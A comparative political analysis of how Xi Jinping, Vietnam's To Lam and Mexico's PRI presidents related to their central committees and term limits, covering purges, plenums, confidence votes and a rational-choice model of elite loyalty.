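The Central Committee that elected Xi in 2022 had 205 full members and 171 alternates, who attend without a vote and fill vacancies. According to Brookings, the most senior leaders in practice choose the committee through backroom negotiations, and Xi was by then in the strongest position to negotiate. He has since removed many of its members. Attendance at its plenums fell from 364 in July 2024 to 315 in October 2025 and 279 at the fifth plenum of October 26–29, 2026.

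The fifth plenum confirmed the expulsion of 33 people from the party, 24 of them full members of the committee. Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore estimated in The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* that the party had expelled about a fifth of the full members since 2022. Published counts come to 37 of 205, or 18 percent. Brookings counted three full members purged before the 2025 plenum and ten at it, and the fifth plenum added 24. These members had already come through ten years of Xi's anti-corruption campaign before he promoted them. Antena 3's *Xi Jinping a exclus din partid un număr record de lideri*, citing the BBC, put the number removed in his third term at 51, compared with 35 in his first and five in his second.

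The armed forces lost the most. Of the 44 uniformed officers the party elected as full members in 2022, only two kept their seats, according to The Tribune's *Displeased by spotty obedience, Xi continues culling party leaders* (2026). Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, whose career was in military discipline rather than command, remain of the Central Military Commission's seven members. The plenum promoted Zhang to the Politburo, the first such promotion between congresses since 1994.

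Zhang Youxia was the most important of the fallen officers. He had combat experience, which is rare in the Chinese army, and his father had fought beside Xi's father in the civil war. If any general could have backed Xi in a leadership fight, as Marshal Zhukov backed Khrushchev in 1957, or refused to, it was probably Zhang. Investigators took up his case in January 2026, and the party announced his expulsion in September. The charges included disloyalty and forming factions as well as corruption, and analysts found them unusually explicit, according to *China's Politburo shrinks as graft crackdown spreads* (2026). It is unknown whether he had organized anyone against Xi.

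Chen Gang thinks the vote on the expulsions gave Xi the whole party's endorsement for his campaign, but it did so only formally. Most of the cases were public before the members arrived, and they were ratifying decisions that others had already made, as the Soviet committee did with Beria in July 1953. The number of empty seats was also a warning to any member who had doubts.

The plenum also set the next party congress for the second half of 2027. The party has since begun to select the 2,360 delegates and plans to finish by the end of June. 이 (2026), in *"내 후계자는 없다" 시진핑, 20년 장기집권 길 열리나*, reported that organizers are to exclude anyone they judge politically unfit, whatever the person's other merits. If the congress and the new committee give Xi a fourth term, he will stay in office until 2032, when he will be 79. According to the Chinese writer Deng Yuwen's analysis in Fakti's *Xi Jinping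 knows what kind of successor he is looking for*, officials born in the 1970s are moving into provincial governorships, but none of them is a recognized successor.

On November 24, less than a month after the plenum, the discipline commission announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai. He was the fourth member of the 2022 Politburo to fall, which left 21 people on it. Jiang, Li Qiang and Xi had all held his post before rising to the top leadership. In KPBS's *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining* (2026), Joseph Torigian remarked that such men look on paper like people Xi would appreciate, and that observers can easily invent reasons for their removal afterwards. His caution applies to every explanation of a particular purge. The remaining members also cannot work out why colleagues were removed, so they don't know what would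 keep them safe.

### A stronger party with a weaker hold on its leader

The party as an organization gained power over the same years. It moved work from government ministries into its own commissions, wrote its leadership into the body of the constitution and enforced discipline on a much larger scale. The authorities opened 1.01 million corruption cases in 2025, up from 155,000 in 2012, according to The Tribune. In October 2026 a senior discipline official said 7.9 million people had been punished since Xi took office, including more than 960 senior officials (KIOS's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026)).

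A strong party does not necessarily restrain its leader, and Zeng's distinction between dominance and institutionalization fits China after 2012 well. The party became more dominant over ministries, courts, companies and the army, and the same changes made it less able to bind its own head. A discipline commission that can detain a provincial governor without asking the province can also detain a Politburo member, and it takes its direction from the general secretary. Commissions that let the center overrule a ministry also let Xi overrule the premier. Xi strengthened only the lines of command that led to him, and nobody strengthened the Central Committee's few powers over him.

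Unlike Stalin, Xi has also kept calling the Central Committee at least once a year, as the party constitution has required since 1982. Boix and Svolik's model predicts that a ruler who no longer needs allies will let such institutions lapse, but so far Xi has not. The most likely reason is that the meetings let him pass instructions to several hundred powerful officials and show them, and the country, who is in favor.

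In The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences*, Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute reads the campaign more generously. She thinks Xi cares less about purging rivals than about building a disciplined system that will keep pursuing his priorities under later leaders. Chong Ja Ian, a scholar affiliated with Carnegie China, says the campaign will expand or shrink with how secure Xi feels, regardless of how much corruption there is. Osman's reading explains why the campaign reaches so many minor officials who could never threaten Xi, but it explains his handling of the succession less well. A system meant to outlast its founder needs an accepted way to replace him, and Xi dismantled the existing one without creating another.

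### Why his colleagues let it happen

One explanation is that nearly every senior official is open to a corruption charge. Officials in China's boom years commonly took gifts, helped relatives into business or paid for promotion, and a leader who controls the investigators can choose whose case to open. Xi also ended the assumption that top leaders were exempt. Zhou Yongkang, expelled from the party in 2014 and jailed for life the next year, was the first current or former Standing Committee member to be prosecuted since the trial of the Gang of Four. Old associations can still put officials at risk years later. Huang Qifan, a former mayor of Chongqing, survived the purges of two of his party secretaries, Bo Xilai and Sun Zhengcai, but came under investigation himself in October 2026.

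Fear of the files explains well why officials stay silent, but it should also give them a common motive to act, as Khrushchev's transfers of officials did in 1964. Xi has threatened more people than Khrushchev did, and with prison as well as transfer. The main difference is that Khrushchev's KGB chief joined the plot against him. As far as anyone knows, none of Xi's discipline chiefs has worked against him, and he has rewarded them. Wang Qishan became vice president, Zhao Leji moved from the discipline commission to the head of the legislature, and Zhang Shengmin got a Politburo seat. The explanation therefore depends on the investigators' loyalty, which it does not explain.

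A second explanation is that the rules written after Mao set no term limit for the party and military leadership, so Xi had nothing to repeal in October 2022 and the Central Committee had no breach to judge. Still, the legislature repealed the presidential term limit in Article 79 two weeks after the proposal was published, which suggests that a limit in the party's charter would have fared little better. A charter limit on the general secretary would have forced Xi to ask a party congress for an amendment, giving his colleagues a date on which to oppose him, but by 2017 or 2022 he had probably already secured the delegates.

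In *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018), Susan Shirk, a political scientist who served in the US State Department, treats the post-Mao rules as a real attempt to disperse power, with regular succession as their centerpiece. She has also argued that many in the elite wanted more central authority after Hu Jintao, because his Standing Committee had let its members build private domains, corruption had spread into the army and the police, and the Bo Xilai affair had exposed a split at the top just before the handover. The timing is good evidence for this. In November 2012, when Xi was only taking office and could not have imposed the change, the leadership cut the Standing Committee from nine members to seven and left the police chief off it. Hu gave up the military chairmanship that same week. Both changes gave Xi power that other leaders could have withheld.

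But people who wanted a stronger center in 2012 did not necessarily want a leader with no term limit. If support for the 2018 amendment had been as wide as the vote suggested, the leadership would have had less reason to leave it out of the January communique or to censor people who argued about it.

Another explanation is free riding, in which each official leaves others to bear the risk of resisting a leader and hopes to share the benefit. A Politburo member who opposed the third term would have faced ruin if he failed, while everyone would have shared the gains of success, such as an open succession and safer careers. The plotters of 1964 overcame this problem through months of private talks. Chinese officials may be less able to hold such talks, since the party treats forming cliques as an offense in itself, as Zhang Youxia's charges showed. The weakness of this account is that contentment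 would produce the same result, with no objections and a nearly unanimous vote.

Different explanations fit different years. Shirk's is the most convincing up to about 2016, when Xi's colleagues were still numerous enough to resist him and seem to have thought that stronger leadership served their interests. Free riding and the lack of a written limit matter more in 2017 and 2018, when his tenure became the issue. After 2022, the threat of investigation may be a sufficient explanation. In Svolik's terms, Xi moved from a contested autocracy to an established one, and his colleagues may have recognized the change only after it had happened. Records of the Politburo's discussions could overturn this ordering, but they are unlikely to appear soon.

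### Compliance on paper

Xi controls appointments and investigations, but he does not control what several million officials do every day. In January 2026 he complained about "two-faced" cadres who proclaim their loyalty and then do as they please. Anthony Saich of the Harvard Kennedy School told The Straits Times that Xi remains frustrated with local officials, who often feign compliance or stay passive instead of pushing his program.

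The party disciplined 46,000 officials in 2023 and 118,000 in 2025 for "formalism" (going through the motions) or "bureaucratism" (passing the buck), according to The Tribune. The number for the first eight months of 2026 was 16 percent higher than in the same period of 2025. The newspaper does not give its source, and the figures partly reflect how hard inspectors were looking. Still, such a steep rise after more than a decade of campaigning suggests that the administration is not obedient.

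Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich told The Straits Times that punishment does not cure the problem. Officials face penalties both for making mistakes and for failing to act, so the safest course is to work visibly. They document everything, chase rankings and report the numbers their superiors want. When inspectors punish them for formalism, they document their efforts against it. Shengyu Wang of the Asia Society Policy Institute adds that the center wants local officials to meet ambitious economic and technological targets with very little money. Trying something new risks a failure that can end a career years later.

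Passive officials do limit Xi. He depends on them to carry out his policies and report honestly, and they can avoid doing either. Party offices now hope to reduce this problem by supervising officials with AI. But passive resistance does nothing to enforce a term rule. County secretaries who pad their reports may slow down a policy in a hundred counties at once without ever having spoken to one another. Removing a leader takes coordination, and these officials protect themselves by avoiding anything that could look like it. Khrushchev's provincial secretaries also disliked their orders, but they sat on a committee that could still be turned against him. Xi replaces the members of his committee faster than any leader since Mao, and in October 2026 he left at least 14 of the vacancies unfilled.

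## Vietnam's divided top posts and To Lam, 2012–2026

To Lam, the general secretary of the Communist Party of Vietnam, was also elected state president in April 2026. China's party leader has also been state president since 1993, but in Vietnam the two posts had normally gone to different people. As late as November 2024, Radio Free Asia's *Việt Nam* (2024) called Vietnam the only communist country that kept them apart. Vietnam also had a written limit of two consecutive terms for the party leader, which China lacked. The party broke that limit in 2021 without repealing it.

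### Four pillars and a committee that votes

Le Duan dominated the Vietnamese party from 1960 until his death in 1986, the year it began the market reforms known as Doi Moi. His successors divided the leadership among four offices, which Vietnamese call the "four pillars". The general secretary runs the party, and the prime minister runs the government, including its budgets and state companies. The state president is a largely ceremonial head of state, and the chair of the National Assembly leads the legislature. By custom, the party also tried to spread these posts among the country's north, center and south.

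Vietnam's Central Committee was more active than China's because Vietnam divided its top posts. The general secretary and the prime minister had separate followings and could not simply give each other orders, so when they disagreed, each needed a majority of the committee. Many members led provinces and depended on the prime minister for investment as much as on the general secretary for promotion. Party congresses also put more candidates on the ballot than there were seats, so members had some reason to care what their colleagues thought of them. In 2001, by most accounts, the committee dropped General Secretary Le Kha Phieu although most of the Politburo wanted to keep him.

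The formal procedure leaves some room for competition. Viet Nam News' *14th National Congress elects 200 members of the new Party Central Committee* (2026) describes five steps for choosing a general secretary. The new committee first hears whom the outgoing committee, the new Politburo and the congress delegates have proposed. Its members can then nominate others or themselves. In practice, the outgoing committee usually settles the choice weeks earlier, so the real contest takes place at its last few plenums.

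### The committee protects a prime minister

Nguyen Tan Dung, prime minister from 2006, pushed for fast growth led by large state companies. By 2012 growth had slowed, the state shipbuilder Vinashin had nearly collapsed, and police had arrested a banker thought to be close to Dung. General secretary Nguyen Phu Trong and state president Truong Tan Sang were his rivals.

After two months of preparation, the Politburo and the Secretariat spent 21 days on criticism and self-criticism. The Politburo then asked the Central Committee to discipline it collectively and to consider disciplining one of its members. The committee met from October 1 to 15, as many days as Khrushchev's Central Committee met in its busiest year. According to the official account, VietNamNet's *Important decisions made at PCC's 6th plenum* (2012), the committee considered the matter carefully and decided to punish neither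 the Politburo nor the member. It told the Politburo to correct its shortcomings so that "hostile forces" could not exploit them.

The party never named the member, but Bangkok Post's *Vietnam PM escapes punishment despite censure* reported that observers took him to be Dung. The 175 committee members did not publish their reasons. The main one was probably that many of them benefited from the investment and company posts Dung's government had distributed. They may also have feared the precedent, since a committee that punished a prime minister for bad loans could later punish a provincial secretary for the same thing.

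As in Moscow in 1957, a larger committee had protected a powerful man from a majority of his closest colleagues. The committee showed some independence, but it limited the Politburo rather than Dung, who by then was often called the most powerful prime minister Vietnam had ever had. Its members seem to have voted for the leader who threatened them least.

The party then experimented with confidence votes. In June 2013 the National Assembly rated the country's senior officials for the first time, and more than 160 deputies, about 32 percent of the Assembly, rated Dung negatively. Sang received only 28 negative votes, according to *Vietnam's Prime Minister Slammed in Rare Confidence Vote*. Dung recovered in November 2014, when 64.4 percent of deputies expressed "high confidence" in him and 13.7 percent "low confidence", according to *Doubts Raised Over Vietnamese Leadership Confidence Vote*.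 The ballot had no option to express no confidence. An official was advised to resign only if more than half the deputies chose "low confidence", according to Hanoi Times' *Vietnam National Assembly Chairwoman and Prime Minister top in confidence vote*, published when the Assembly voted again in 2018. No official came close to that threshold in any of these votes.

The Central Committee's vote mattered more. On January 10, 2015, its members rated everyone on the Politburo and the Secretariat. Ap Bac's *CPVCC casts confidence vote on Politburo, Secretariat members* (2015) reported the vote but not the results. Unconfirmed figures circulated online put Dung first. A vote like this could make it easier for officials to act together against a leader, because a secret ballot gives members in an afternoon the information that the plotters of 1964 took months to collect, without anyone having to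 speak first.

### Exceptions for Trong

In January 2016 Dung was finishing his second and last permitted term as prime minister and wanted to become general secretary. Trong, the incumbent, wanted to stay. The party's age limit for the post was 65. Trong was 71 and Dung 66, so either would need an exception, and the outgoing Central Committee had to decide who got it.

The Central Committee chose Trong at its plenums in December and January. Under a 2014 election regulation, committee members it had not nominated were expected to decline nominations from the floor. Nearly a fifth of the congress delegates reportedly nominated Dung anyway. He asked to withdraw, the congress agreed, and he was not on the new committee, according to Bangkok Post's *Vietnam begins new era as premier loses top party post*. *The power struggle concludes* (Ebbighausen, 2016) described the result as a victory for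 the party's conservatives. It was also a victory for the committee, which had protected Dung in 2012 but now refused to give him the party leadership on top of the power he already had.

Trong had seemed the safer choice, but he gradually became more powerful than any general secretary since Le Duan. In 2013 the party had moved the steering committee on corruption from the prime minister's control to Trong's, and after the 2016 congress he used it against Dung's circle. Dinh La Thang, a Politburo member who had run the state oil company PetroVietnam, lost his seat in 2017 and went to prison the next year. In *Political infighting seen behind rare call to discipline Vietnam Politburo member*, Tuong Lai, a former director of the Vietnam Academy of Social Sciences, suspected infighting and asked why the party had repeatedly promoted Thang if his misconduct was so old.

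President Tran Dai Quang died in September 2018, and Trong took over the presidency while remaining general secretary. The party presented this as a practical way to fill the vacancy rather than a new model, and it separated the posts again in April 2021.

The two-term rule was harder to get around. The party's statutes limit a general secretary to two consecutive terms, and Trong had held the post since January 2011. By most accounts he wanted Tran Quoc Vuong, who ran the Secretariat's daily work, to succeed him, but neither Vuong nor any other candidate could win enough support in the Central Committee. In January 2021 the congress gave Trong, then 76 and in poor health, a third term as a "special case" without changing the statutes.

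The congress clearly broke the limit, and it was also the body entitled to judge the breach. The committee could block the leader's chosen heir but had not agreed on a replacement, and its members found an old man they all knew easier to accept than a rival's candidate. A similar limit in China might therefore have helped less than it seems, because the people who enforce such a rule can also agree to waive it.

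### The police minister outlasts the others

To Lam spent his career in the Ministry of Public Security, which controls the police and domestic intelligence. He joined in 1979 and became deputy minister in 2010 and minister in 2016, according to Tuoi Tre News. Trong decided how far the anti-corruption campaign, known as the "blazing furnace", should go, and Lam's investigators built many of the cases.

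From late 2022 the campaign reached the top four offices. Two deputy prime ministers, Pham Binh Minh and Vu Duc Dam, lost their posts around the new year. President Nguyen Xuan Phuc resigned in January 2023. His successor, Vo Van Thuong, resigned in March 2024 after barely a year. Vuong Dinh Hue, the chair of the National Assembly, resigned in April, and Truong Thi Mai, who ran the Secretariat's daily work, followed in May. They formally accepted responsibility for violations, some committed by subordinates, and the Central Committee approved each departure at a short meeting. By May 2024, six of the eighteen Politburo members elected in 2021 had left.

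Each resignation also removed a possible successor. Under a 2020 party regulation, a general secretary should have served at least one full term on the Politburo. When Trong died in July 2024, only two sitting members, Lam and Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh, met this condition. The regulation was meant to exclude inexperienced candidates, but combined with the investigations it left the committee almost no choice. Lam had become state president in May, and in August the committee elected him general secretary.

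In 2012 the committee had refused to punish Prime Minister Dung because his followers could outvote his accusers, yet it accepted all of these resignations. By 2023 the premier's office no longer supported such an independent network, and the accusations came with police evidence against individuals. Members who defended a colleague might have drawn attention to their own files. Like Xi Jinping's investigators, Lam apparently stayed loyal to his leader. But Trong was old and ill, so Lam, who held the files, was well placed to succeed him.

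Lam held both top posts for less than three months. On October 21, 2024, he gave up the presidency to Luong Cuong, an army general, which looked like a concession to the army and to the custom of divided posts. According to AsiaOne's *Vietnam's top leader To Lam consolidates power, gets China-style mandate*, Lam kept traveling abroad and meeting foreign leaders much as if he were still president.

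### The congress of January 2026

The party congress of January 19–23, 2026, closed a day and a half ahead of schedule. CFR's *Vietnam's Most Important Party Congress in Years Entrenches Repression* took the early finish as a sign of less argument over posts than at earlier congresses. The new Central Committee reelected Lam unanimously, and The Japan News' *Vietnam Leader To Lam Consolidates Power with Reelection* (2026) gives his age as 68, three years above the old limit. Cuong and Chinh were left off the committee, which ruled them out of senior office. At the opening session Tran Cam Tu, who by then ran the Secretariat's daily work, called the general secretary "the nucleus of leadership" (The Business Times' *To Lam retains Vietnam's top job in pivotal leadership refresh* (2026)).

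On April 7 the National Assembly elected Lam, the only nominee, president for five years. Mint's *To Lam elected Vietnam's President with 99% vote* notes that earlier leaders had held both the party leadership and the presidency under unusual conditions, as Trong did when a president died. Lam was the first to secure both posts through a party congress, so the combination was now planned to last a full term.

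| Post | Before the 2026 congress | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General secretary | To Lam | To Lam |
| State president | Luong Cuong | To Lam |
| Prime minister | Pham Minh Chinh | Le Minh Hung |
| National Assembly chair | Tran Thanh Man | Tran Thanh Man |
| Standing member of the Secretariat | Tran Cam Tu | Tran Cam Tu |

Lam also heads the party's Central Military Commission and, as president, the National Defense and Security Council. Hung, born in 1970, ran the central bank and then the party's personnel department, but never a province, so he brought a much smaller following to the premiership than Dung did. The leaders who lost out retired honorably. On November 23, Lam handed Cuong and Chinh their retirement papers at a ceremony in Hanoi, and the party decorated 25 former committee members, according to VietnamPlus' *Top leader presents retirement decisions to senior officials*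 (2026). Because Phuc and Thuong had left in disgrace, officials asked to leave in 2026 had a reason to go quietly.

In August 2026 Lam chaired the first meeting of a committee to review the party statutes before the next congress, due in 2031. Viet Nam News' *Party Statutes must be practical, future-ready* (2026) reports that he wants them to be concise and enduring. The statutes contain the two-term rule, so if the party counts the partial term that Lam began in 2024, he will need an exception or an amendment to continue after 2031, when he will be 73. He also leads a Politburo team inspecting the party committee of the National Assembly, whose chair was once meant to balance the general secretary. The third round of the inspection looked at personnel, according to Viet Nam News' *Draft report on third inspection round of NA Party Committee's Standing Board* (2026).

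### Who can still balance him

In Fulcrum's *Vietnam's Reconfigured Leadership* (2026), Nguyen Khac Giang of Singapore's ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute counts the members of the new Central Committee by background. The army has 32 of the 180 full seats and the Ministry of Public Security has 14. Together they hold about 26 percent, well below the 41.9 percent that soldiers and police held in 1986. The army therefore outnumbers Lam's old ministry on the committee that could dismiss him.

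The army has reasons to use those seats. It owns large businesses, and Lam has given the police more authority over companies and legislation. Analysts told The Japan News that this had sharpened an old rivalry between the army and the police. The army is also represented at a senior level by Phan Van Giang, the defense minister, who sits on the Politburo and became a deputy prime minister in April. But it did not get its way in 2026, since Cuong lost his committee seat in January and Lam became president in April. CFR concludes that the army was outflanked.

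Nguyen Khac Giang thinks seat counts understate Lam's position because his people hold the more useful offices. Twenty full committee members were born in Hung Yen, Lam's small home province, second only to Ninh Binh with 24. Officials linked to Hung Yen or to the police also hold a disproportionate share of provincial party secretary posts. The party had long wanted to post secretaries outside their home provinces to keep them from building local power bases, and Lam enforced this more fully than his predecessors. The practice also lets whoever runs the center choose the secretaries.

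He concludes that the guardrails still exist but are harder to use, and that a later congress could restore them. The committee still meets often, and it opened its fourth plenum on October 5, less than nine months after its election (VietnamPlus' *14th Party Central Committee convenes fourth plenum*). Its members' median age is 55 and at least half could serve again in 2031, so they have a stake in what follows. For now, though, a dissatisfied member has no second leader to support. Most of the committee's influence had come from being able to choose between Dung and Trong when the two were quarreling.

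### Fewer provinces, almost as many votes

Between those two elections as general secretary, Lam carried out what the Los Angeles Times' *Vietnam elects Communist Party chief as president, echoing China's power structure* (2026) calls the biggest bureaucratic overhaul since the 1980s. In March 2025 the government cut the number of ministries and ministry-level agencies from 22 to 17. On July 1 it cut the number of provinces and centrally run cities from 63 to 34. *Opening of the 14th Party Congress* (2026), a commentary hostile to Lam, gives the same provincial figures, which match the 46 percent reduction reported by Fulcrum. The reform also abolished all 696 district-level units, which sat between the provinces and the communes, and merged some 10,000 communes into about 3,300.

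The job losses are less certain. News reports in early 2025 mentioned a plan to cut about 100,000 posts, and The Japan News reported a year later that Lam had cut tens of thousands. Some of the work moved to other offices. Mint reported delays and confusion.

Lam abolished 29 provinces six months before a party congress, in a year when, The Business Times notes, Vietnamese leaders usually slow down. This should have been dangerous for him. Khrushchev divided the Soviet provincial party committees in 1962, and two years later the provincial secretaries voted him out. But Vietnam's Central Committee reelected Lam without a dissenting vote.

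The distribution of seats explains much of this. According to Fulcrum, provincial and local officials lost only about 10 percent of their places on the Central Committee and still hold roughly 30 percent of it. They lost six or seven seats, while a cut in proportion to the provinces would have taken nearly thirty. Lam spared these officials, who vote on the leader, and the heaviest losses fell on clerks and on district officials, who have no seats on the committee. Khrushchev's reform, by contrast, took away half the responsibilities of the officials who sat on his committee.

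The merger still weakened those members' independence. Each province has two top posts, the party secretary and the chair of the people's committee, so the number of these posts fell from 126 to 68. Displacing so many incumbents at once let the center decide who got the remaining posts, and officials from just six provinces now hold half of them. The district chiefs whom a secretary had promoted over many years, and who supported him at provincial congresses, have lost their posts. A secretary sent to a newly merged province has no such following there, and he owes his job to Hanoi.

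There is no direct evidence that Lam intended this. The government gave cost and speed as its reasons, and both were real problems in a country with 63 provinces for about 100 million people. The effect may not last. The remaining secretaries govern provinces almost twice as large on average, with no district officials between them and the communes. A capable secretary could build a stronger base by 2031 than his predecessors had. On the evidence so far, the overhaul kept the provincial votes on the committee but made the secretaries who cast them more dependent on the leader.

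The police ministry also closed its district stations, but in the same reorganization it took over driving licenses and network security from other ministries. It runs the national population database, which covers about 100 million people, as well as the identity app that citizens use to deal with the state and a national data center that opened in August 2025. Lam was the minister when the population database went into service in 2021.

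These systems made it easier to manage without the districts. A commune clerk who can look up a birth or residence record no longer needs a district office to certify it, and residents can file many applications online. But the systems are ordinary record-keeping software, and clerks still handle the cases.

AI had almost nothing to do with the cut. The government merged offices by decree and paid officials to retire early, and no published figure attributes any of the lost posts to AI. A Politburo resolution of December 2024 did make digital transformation a national priority. Xinhua's *Vietnam's 14th Party Central Committee convenes 3rd meeting* (2026) reports that Lam told the July 2026 plenum that AI and other technologies must bring higher productivity and stronger competitiveness, but he was discussing economic growth, and the districts had closed a year earlier.

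## Mexico's single-term presidency, and how often such rules hold

Vietnam's party set aside its two-term limit in 2021 because the Central Committee could not agree on a successor. Mexico's ruling party had a stricter limit of one term, and after 1933 it never made an exception. Eleven presidents, from Lázaro Cárdenas in 1934 to Ernesto Zedillo in 1994, took office, served six years and never returned to the presidency. In 2000 Zedillo handed over to an opposition candidate who had won the election. Mexico had always let opposition parties run, although the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) expected to win and nearly always did. Many authoritarian regimes hold elections of this kind, but Magaloni, in *Voting for Autocracy*, singles out Mexico for using them to replace the president. In most of the others, the same president wins repeatedly and only lower offices change hands.

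### A re-election and a murder

The Mexican revolution began in 1910 as a revolt against Porfirio Díaz, who had ruled for over thirty years. His opponents demanded "no re-election", the same demand Díaz had made when he seized power in 1876. The constitution of 1917 gave presidents a four-year term and banned re-election altogether.

The prohibition lasted ten years. Álvaro Obregón, the revolution's most successful general, was president from 1920 to 1924 and then handed over to his ally Plutarco Elías Calles. In January 1927 an amendment allowed a former president to return after sitting out a term, and a year later another lengthened the term to six years. Two generals, Francisco Serrano and Arnulfo Gómez, ran against Obregón as opponents of re-election. The government accused them of rebellion, and soldiers shot both in the autumn of 1927. Obregón won unopposed in July 1928.

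Just over two weeks later José de León Toral, a young Catholic militant, shot Obregón dead at a lunch in Mexico City. Toral acted because of the government's campaign against the Church, but many of Obregón's followers suspected Calles, and staying in power would have seemed to confirm their suspicion. In September Calles told Congress that he would not extend his term or return to the presidency, and that Mexico had to stop being a country of one man and become a nation of institutions. He persuaded the leading generals to leave the interim presidency to a civilian, Emilio Portes Gil. In March 1929 he founded the National Revolutionary Party, which brought the revolutionary generals, local bosses and regional parties into one organization. After two changes of name it became the PRI.

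According to Magaloni, politicians created the party explicitly to prevent a personal dictatorship. They could share the benefits of power as long as no one took everything. She thinks Obregón's murder helped them enforce this arrangement by giving them a focal point, an event that everyone knew about and expected others to respond to in the same way. If a later president sought another term, each politician could assume that the others also remembered Obregón and would resist. Toral did not kill Obregón for seeking to return to the presidency, but his motive matters little here because a focal point only requires politicians to expect the same reaction from one another.

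### Calles governs without the office

At first the new party did not restrain its founder, Calles. Three men served in turn during the six-year term Obregón had won, and Calles dominated all of them from outside the presidency. One of them, Pascual Ortiz Rubio, resigned in 1932 after losing Calles's support. A ban on re-election could not prevent this dominance, because Calles had not been re-elected.

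In April 1933 Mexico restored its absolute constitutional ban on presidential re-election. Nobody who had been president, whether elected or interim, could hold the office again "in any case or for any reason". The same reform barred members of Congress from consecutive terms in the same chamber. Deputies now needed a new post every three years and senators every six, which created regular openings for lower-ranking politicians. It also made legislators more dependent on whoever controlled the party's nominations, and Cárdenas soon ensured that this was the president.

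Calles had accepted Cárdenas as the party's candidate and expected to manage him as he had managed earlier presidents. In June 1935 he publicly criticized the strikes that Cárdenas was tolerating and recalled what had happened to Ortiz Rubio. Cárdenas asked his whole cabinet to resign and appointed a new one without Calles's men. He replaced army commanders and, over the following months, removed governors loyal to Calles. In April 1936 soldiers took Calles from his home and put him on a plane to the United States, where he stayed until 1941.

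Cárdenas deported Calles without a court order. He could do so because he commanded the army as president, while Calles, though still prestigious, no longer held any post. Later presidents also kept their predecessors at a distance, though more gently. José López Portillo sent Luis Echeverría abroad as an ambassador, and Carlos Salinas left Mexico in 1995 after Zedillo's government arrested his brother. Each new president had a strong interest in making sure the old one really retired, and his new office gave him the power to enforce it. In China in the 1980s, by contrast, retired elders dismissed two party leaders.

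Cárdenas also gave the party a mass membership. He organized workers into one confederation and peasants into another, and won their loyalty with land reform and social legislation. The party had begun as a pact among generals and bosses, but it could now call on people who did not follow any general. Cárdenas could probably have used this following to stay in power or to rule through his successor, as Calles had done, but he did neither and left office in 1940.

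### What an ambitious politician gained by waiting

In Magaloni's model, a rival weighs a plot against his expected career inside the party. In each period he has a chance n of a rewarding post, which is worth o at first and grows in value at a rate π as he is promoted. He discounts each later period by a factor δ, which is below 1 because people prefer rewards sooner. His career is then worth nδo / (1 − δ(1 + π)), provided that δ(1 + π) is also below 1.

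With invented numbers, let n be one half, o be 4 and δ be 0.9. If there is no promotion, π is zero and the career is worth 1.8 / 0.1 = 18. If each post is 5 percent better than the last, it is worth 1.8 / 0.055, or about 33. Rebellion was worth 20 to the rival in the earlier example, so he would rebel if he expected no promotion but stay loyal if he expected to rise. Small differences in the prospect of promotion can therefore decide whether he rebels. A president who overstays keeps the top post from opening up, which slows promotion for everyone below, including people who will never be president themselves.

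The one-term rule also makes the presidency less worth seizing by force. In the earlier example the office was worth 100, a rebel had a 40 percent chance of winning it, and rebelling brought total losses of 20. If a single six-year term is worth only 40, the same rebellion brings 16 − 20, a net loss of 4. The rival does better by waiting, even if that gives him only a one-in-five chance of the presidency. But a general who took the presidency by force might not feel bound by its term limit, and the office would then still be worth 100 to him. The rule deters him only if he expects other politicians to enforce it against him too, as they might after Obregón.

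Politicians also have to believe they have a real chance. Magaloni notes that the president had to deceive several powerful men at once, making each think he was likely to be the successor. Mexican presidents did this by keeping their choice secret until about a year before they left office. Ministers worked hard and avoided offending the president, since any of them might be the *tapado*, or "hidden one", the Mexican term for the undisclosed candidate. After the announcement, the losers had to wait six more years for another chance, and by then some would be too old.

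Several of the losers, along with other discontented politicians, left the party and ran for president. Juan Andreu Almazán did so in 1940, Ezequiel Padilla in 1946 and Miguel Henríquez Guzmán in 1952, and all three lost by the official count. Magaloni argues that the possibility of leaving strengthened the party against its leader. In a one-party state a disappointed minister can only obey or conspire, but where opposition parties are legal he can also take his followers to an election, which is less risky than a coup. A president who wanted to keep the party together therefore had to offer more. Puertas argues in *Ballots for the Boss* that multiparty elections instead weaken coordination among the elite, making it easier for a dictator to gather power. Both effects are plausible. A minister who can leave has more bargaining power, but if he does leave, those who stay have one fewer ally.

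The most serious challenge to the rule came under Miguel Alemán, president from 1946 to 1952. Around 1950 some of his supporters proposed extending his term or allowing him a second one. By most accounts, former presidents Cárdenas and Manuel Ávila Camacho opposed the idea. The campaign faded. Alemán later denied wanting to stay, and how much he encouraged the talk is unclear.

Magaloni's mechanism fits the episode well. Extending Alemán's term would have required an amendment passed by two thirds of Congress and a majority of the state legislatures, so everyone would have seen the violation coming. The ministers who hoped to succeed him would have lost their chance, and two former presidents had given up the office on time. But the same procedure had not stopped Obregón, who obtained his amendment in 1927. The difference was that by 1950 many politicians had planned their careers around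 the rule, and the army no longer had a general like Obregón, whose return politicians had been afraid to oppose.

### Nearly unlimited power for six years

No one in the party could make a sitting president change course, let alone remove him. He was commander-in-chief, decided who ran for governor or Congress, and could use a compliant Senate to unseat governors who displeased him. In September 1982, three months before leaving office, López Portillo nationalized the country's private banks after consulting only a few people. The president-elect, Miguel de la Madrid, had no part in the decision and spent his term dealing with the results.

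According to Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship*, the agreements behind the party gave each president one six-year term and let him handpick his successor. All ten presidents after Cárdenas had served in their predecessor's cabinet. Choosing his successor gave an outgoing president some confidence about his safety and his friends' careers, which made him less likely to fight the term limit. He needed someone the unions, governors and other ministers would accept, and formal rules could also narrow his choice. When a gunman killed the PRI's candidate, Luis Donaldo Colosio, in March 1994, every minister still in the cabinet was already ineligible, because the constitution required ministers to resign six months before the election to run. President Salinas settled on Zedillo, who had left the cabinet to run Colosio's campaign.

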